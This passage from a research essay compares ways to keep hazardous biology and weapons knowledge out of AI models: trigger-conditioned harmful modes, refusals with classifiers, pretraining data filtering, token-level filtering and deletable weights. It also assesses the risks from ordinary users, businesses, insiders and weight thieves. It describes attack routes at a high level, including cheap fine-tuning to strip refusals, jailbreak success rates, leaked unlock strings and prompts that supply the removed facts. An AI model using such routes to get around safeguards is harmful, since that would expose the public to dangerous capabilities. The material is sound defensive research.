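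Governments face a similar comparison with open models in general. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. It also recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and to act as models became more capable. A developer who accepts that reasoning for an ordinary open model could accept it for one with a harmful mode if the mode adds little risk. The developer would need to measure the added risk before release, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

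### When someone steals the weights

Theft differs from publication mainly in who gets the model. A group able to steal a leading company's weights can almost certainly remove refusals too, so a built-in mode would save it little work. The thieves may also have a strong reason not to share their copy. In the example of the 1,000 people, nearly everyone who obtained a stolen model would be among the 300 who could alter the weights.

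Thieves who get the weights might not get the condition, because a provider can store the two in separate systems and have different employees handle them. This precaution is sensible, but it protects only against thieves who can't or won't fine-tune the model. If the string leaks later, the provider can change it in its own copy of the model, but the stolen copy will keep responding to the old one.

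Theft would still be a problem if the developer left out the harmful mode. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so a thief who took the public model would also have the one Anthropic reserves for vetted users, without the classifiers that separate the two. The model's own refusals would be the only safeguard left. A trained-in condition that switched off those refusals would make the stolen model somewhat easier to misuse, but the weights would contain the ability to write exploits either way.

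A provider that wants a harmful mode for its red team can reduce the risk from theft by leaving that mode out of the copies that serve the public. Those copies run on many machines, often in several data centers, and each one is another target. A red team needs only a few copies on a closely guarded system. If only the red team's copies have the harmful mode, a thief who breaks into the public service gets a model without it and still has to remove the refusals.

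## Would separately trained models be safer?

A provider could train two models, a restricted one for the public that never learned the dangerous material and a permissive one for vetted users. This would go further than keeping a harmful mode off its public servers. No string, forged or leaked, would unlock the material in the restricted model. How much this helps depends on how early in training the two models diverge.

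If the developer pretrains one base model and fine-tunes two copies, one to refuse harmful requests and one to answer them, both copies keep what the base learned. The refusing copy is then an ordinary safety-trained model, and anyone who holds its weights can remove the refusals for a few dollars. The permissive models that AI companies keep for internal work are probably of this kind. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a "helpful-only" version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which presumably shares a base with the public version, to answer questions about weapons, then checked whether their data filters caught the answers. So a developer may need a permissive model to build a restricted one.

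Pretraining the two models on different data separates them more deeply. Chen and colleagues point out that conditional training still teaches a model harmful knowledge that jailbreaks might bring out. Data filtering removes the harmful material before the model can learn it.

### Filtering the pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. The goal was to keep the kind of biology that WMDP-Bio tests out of the training data.

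Their filter has two stages. First, a program checks each document against a blocklist that a language model compiled from WMDP's 24,453 biology documents. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass immediately. The rest go to a small classifier, which judges whether a document is about hazardous biology or only shares its vocabulary. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model did.

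The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For both of their main filtered models, they skipped the classifier in the first phase of training and dropped every document that the blocklist flagged, 8.4% of the total. In the second phase, they removed 9.4% of the documents for one model using the blocklist alone, and 5.0% for the other using the blocklist and the classifier. They replaced the removed documents with other text so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

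Filtering did not visibly reduce general ability on tests of common sense, reading and non-biological knowledge. Hazardous knowledge was harder to measure, because anyone who always picks the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%. Every score on the full exam, including those for Token Inoculation, should therefore be treated with caution. To address this problem, the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, on which the filtered models did no better than chance.

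### Ten thousand steps of retraining

The more important test was whether someone with the weights could restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on WMDP's biology documents for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

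This is a much higher barrier than refusals provide, but it isn't high in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so an attacker who can run it at all can run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the right text may be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to collect. They acknowledge that nobody knows how good the text has to be for the attack to work.

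### When the prompt supplies what is missing

The filtered models do well on two of scasper's tests for a removed ability, jailbreaks and fine-tuning, but they fail when the prompt contains relevant papers. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

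It is hard to say how serious this failure is. The researchers chose questions that a nonexpert could easily answer with the abstract at hand, so the test shows that the models can understand a short text, but not that they can plan an experiment from multiple papers. The researchers also note that a person with a search tool could find the same text without the model.

In a closed service, the weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give only trusted users' conversations access to a private library of dual-use documents. Vetted users could then work with the restricted model, and the provider might not need a permissive one. It could also log every document the model opened and revoke a customer's access to the library. But a library supplies facts, and an expert may want a model trained on the field's literature. Nobody has compared the two approaches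 for a working virologist.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Harmful knowledge often sits inside harmless documents. An article on water-efficient farming may mention salmonella in one sentence, and a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They treated all of medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. They used a small classifier to label each token in context, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. In the more effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and didn't train the model to predict it.

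The largest model trained with token filtering had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, but showed no measurable loss in other subjects. Restoring their medical knowledge by fine-tuning took 13 times as many tokens as it did after RMU, the strongest unlearning method in the Token Inoculation experiments.

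Rathi and Radford also tested the main argument for conditioning, that a model must know the harmful answers to refuse precisely. They fine-tuned their models to refuse health questions and answer other requests. The token-filtered model, which had never trained on medical tokens, refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. According to Rathi and Radford, a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar from unfamiliar material, which is easy.

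This result doesn't refute *Mark, Don't Erase*, because the two studies set different tasks. Rathi and Radford's models had to refuse a whole field, while the inoculated models had to refuse some questions in a field and answer others that closely resemble them. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were worse than their unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a filtered model may refuse a whole subject well but struggle to separate similar questions within it. *Mark, Don't Erase* argues against filtering, but its main comparison covers only unlearning and refusal methods, so it doesn't show whether filtering or inoculation would be better at separating such questions.

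Anthropic's filtering study found a much smaller effect. Chen and colleagues scored pretraining documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). It didn't significantly harm the model's general knowledge, code or prose. The unfiltered model knew so little that it's unclear from this study how well filtering would work on a highly capable one. Chen and colleagues left testing against fine-tuning attacks to future work.

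A developer has to judge a filter by the model it produces, because a classifier that does well on test documents may not work on real pretraining data. Of the classifiers the researchers tried, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at recognizing harmful documents that a helpful-only version of the same model had written for the test. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining data, filtering slightly increased the trained model's score on the harmful questions. Real documents may differ too much from the artificial ones.

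### Weights that a developer can delete

An intermediate design gets both a restricted and a full model from a single training run by confining the hazardous knowledge to a small set of weights that the developer can later delete.

Ordinary training adjusts every weight according to the gradient, which records how a small change in each one would alter the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking parts of the gradient according to what the model is reading, which lets trainers decide which weights learn from which text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve some weights in every layer for the hazardous subject and treat three kinds of text differently:

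| Training text | Weights the model uses to predict it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled safe | All except the reserved weights | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This doesn't cripple the model, because it has already practised working without them (second row). The reason to prefer this method to filtering is how it handles unlabelled hazardous text (third row). Labelling will always miss some hazardous text, and a filtered model learns from it like any other text. But if the reserved weights already help to predict hazardous text, the model makes smaller errors on the unlabelled examples too, which leaves less for the general weights to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. When they confined learning about the word "California"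 to one position in a model's internal state, that position also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The share that leaked fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

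They then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles (the strict filter). The table expresses each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less training compute. The last column shows how many fine-tuning steps it took to restore the knowledge of biology.

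| | Biology penalty | Medicine, chemistry and environment penalty | General knowledge penalty | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because the saved training time went to other articles. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and damaged neighboring subjects less than the strict filter did, but it slightly reduced knowledge of all other subjects. It also resisted retraining as well as strict filtering did, whereas a model treated with RMU relearned the biology in 50 steps.

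Even before deletion, the full version that a vetted biologist would use knew only about as much biology as an ordinary model after 15% of its training, a penalty of 85%. This was because only a tiny part of the network had been free to learn from biology articles. Shilov and colleagues found that looser masking produced a much better full version and still allowed strong removal. In their main comparison of masking methods, however, the looser variants offered a worse trade-off between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge. A developer may have to choose between giving experts a good model and cleanly deleting biology knowledge from the public version.

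The earlier method had a different drawback. When Cloud and colleagues applied it to 20 virology-related words in a 700-million-parameter model, deleting the reserved weights initially raised the loss on ordinary web text even more than on hazardous biology. Brief fine-tuning repaired most of that damage. After further training on two hazardous documents, the model's loss on hazardous biology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text.

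All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the tests mostly measure how well a model predicts text. A model that scores poorly on such a test might still help someone with a dangerous task. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better on larger models, but Shilov and colleagues worry that large models will learn a lot from the few documents a filter misses. Only much larger training runs can show which effect matters more.

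### Why filtering works poorly on tendencies

A model can't easily work out the details of a laboratory procedure that is missing from its training data. But deceit and abuse use ordinary words and draw on an understanding of people that any useful assistant needs. A filter can remove insults from the training data, but the model will still learn most of the words in them, and what hurts people's feelings, from the rest of the data.

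O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this explains why filtering seems to work against expert knowledge but not against toxicity. Maini and colleagues found that pretraining only on the cleanest text left a model slightly easier to attack after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project and found that the filtered ones didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. Putting examples of harmful answers in the prompt could also get the filtered models to produce harmful answers.

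Filtering could therefore be only part of a replacement for a harmful mode like the one Si and colleagues built, which covers 14 categories of risk. It might keep weapons knowledge out of a restricted model, but the model could still write threats if someone fine-tuned it to. The developer would still need refusal training and external safeguards for such behaviors. A developer who only wants to leave out a mode for abuse doesn't have to pretrain a second model.

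Deletable weights might work better for tendencies, though the evidence comes from a toy experiment. Cloud and colleagues trained a simulated agent to move around a grid with wanted and unwanted targets when they could check only some of the results. They confined the two behaviors to separate modules and then relied on the wanted one. With 5% of targets checked, this worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many checks. They also warn that the approach may not last, because a hacker and a security researcher share most of their skills. A developer might delete the inclination to attack but leave the ability intact, and further training could then bring the inclination back.

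### What a second model costs

A provider that wants fully separate models has to pretrain twice, and pretraining is the most expensive part of building a model. Selective gradient masking would need about 5% more computing than a single run, if the small-scale figure holds. Stella Biderman, a senior author of the *Deep Ignorance* paper, told Fortune that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and slow. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data for its open-weights model. So at least one large developer already considers filtering practical, although publishing one filtered model is cheaper than maintaining a pair.

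Separate models remain expensive after training. The developer has to test each one separately, since a jailbreak or a bias in one may not appear in the other, and repeat the tests for every new version. Mistakes in the filter also take longer to correct. Anthropic could answer a reported bypass of Fable 5 with a new classifier within weeks, but a developer who discovers that a filter missed a dangerous subject has to retrain the model or use weaker methods.

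A developer could produce the permissive model with less compute by continuing to pretrain the restricted one on the removed documents. But if the developer can restore the knowledge easily this way, so can anyone who has the weights and similar documents. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models may not learn knowledge added late as well as knowledge from pretraining. That would make such an attack less effective, but it would also make the permissive model less useful to the experts who need it.

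Legitimate users of the restricted model also get worse answers to some questions. When asked about dry lips, one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models replied that they could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Such an answer is worse than a refusal because the person asking may believe it. A real filter would target a much narrower subject than medicine, but students, doctors and safety officers who work on closely related subjects would notice the gaps first, and many of them would have no vetted account with access to the unrestricted model.

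The permissive model would also still exist. A thief who took it would get everything the restricted model lacks, and an insider could give it to the wrong customer. But separation would let the provider keep the permissive weights on a few guarded machines, which isn't possible for Fable and Mythos because they share the same weights.

### Four designs against four actors

In the table below, "measured" means someone tested the design in roughly that situation, often on a small model or with a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the design works or from a related result, and "unknown" means the published tests don't settle it. The last two rows describe the restricted version, so their entries for someone who holds the weights assume the permissive version stayed secure.

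| Design | Ordinary user | Business that builds on the model | Insider at the provider | Someone who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned model | Measured: simple forgeries fail, but about 7% of jailbreaks in two collections succeed | Inferred: can reach the harmful mode if it learns the condition and the interface accepts it in the right place | Inferred: can select the harmful mode by changing the condition | Measured: supplying the token brings back the hazardous answers |
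| Refusal-trained model with external safeguards | Measured: 74 hours of expert attacks got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone | Measured with classifiers off: harmful responses were about 11 times as common without the consumer system prompt | Inferred: can switch off the safeguards, though the model's own refusals remain | Measured: removing most refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model cost under $5 |
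| Deletable parameters | Unknown: the tests measured text prediction and retraining, not jailbreaks | Inferred: can supply the missing knowledge in documents | Inferred: can copy or misdirect the full version | Measured: relearning biology took as many steps as after strict filtering |
| Separately pretrained restricted model | Measured: attack prompts recover little knowledge unless they contain the missing facts | Inferred: can supply the missing knowledge through documents or a search tool | Inferred: has nothing to unlock in this model but may be able to reach the permissive one | Measured: the model resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, but not retraining combined with supplied text |
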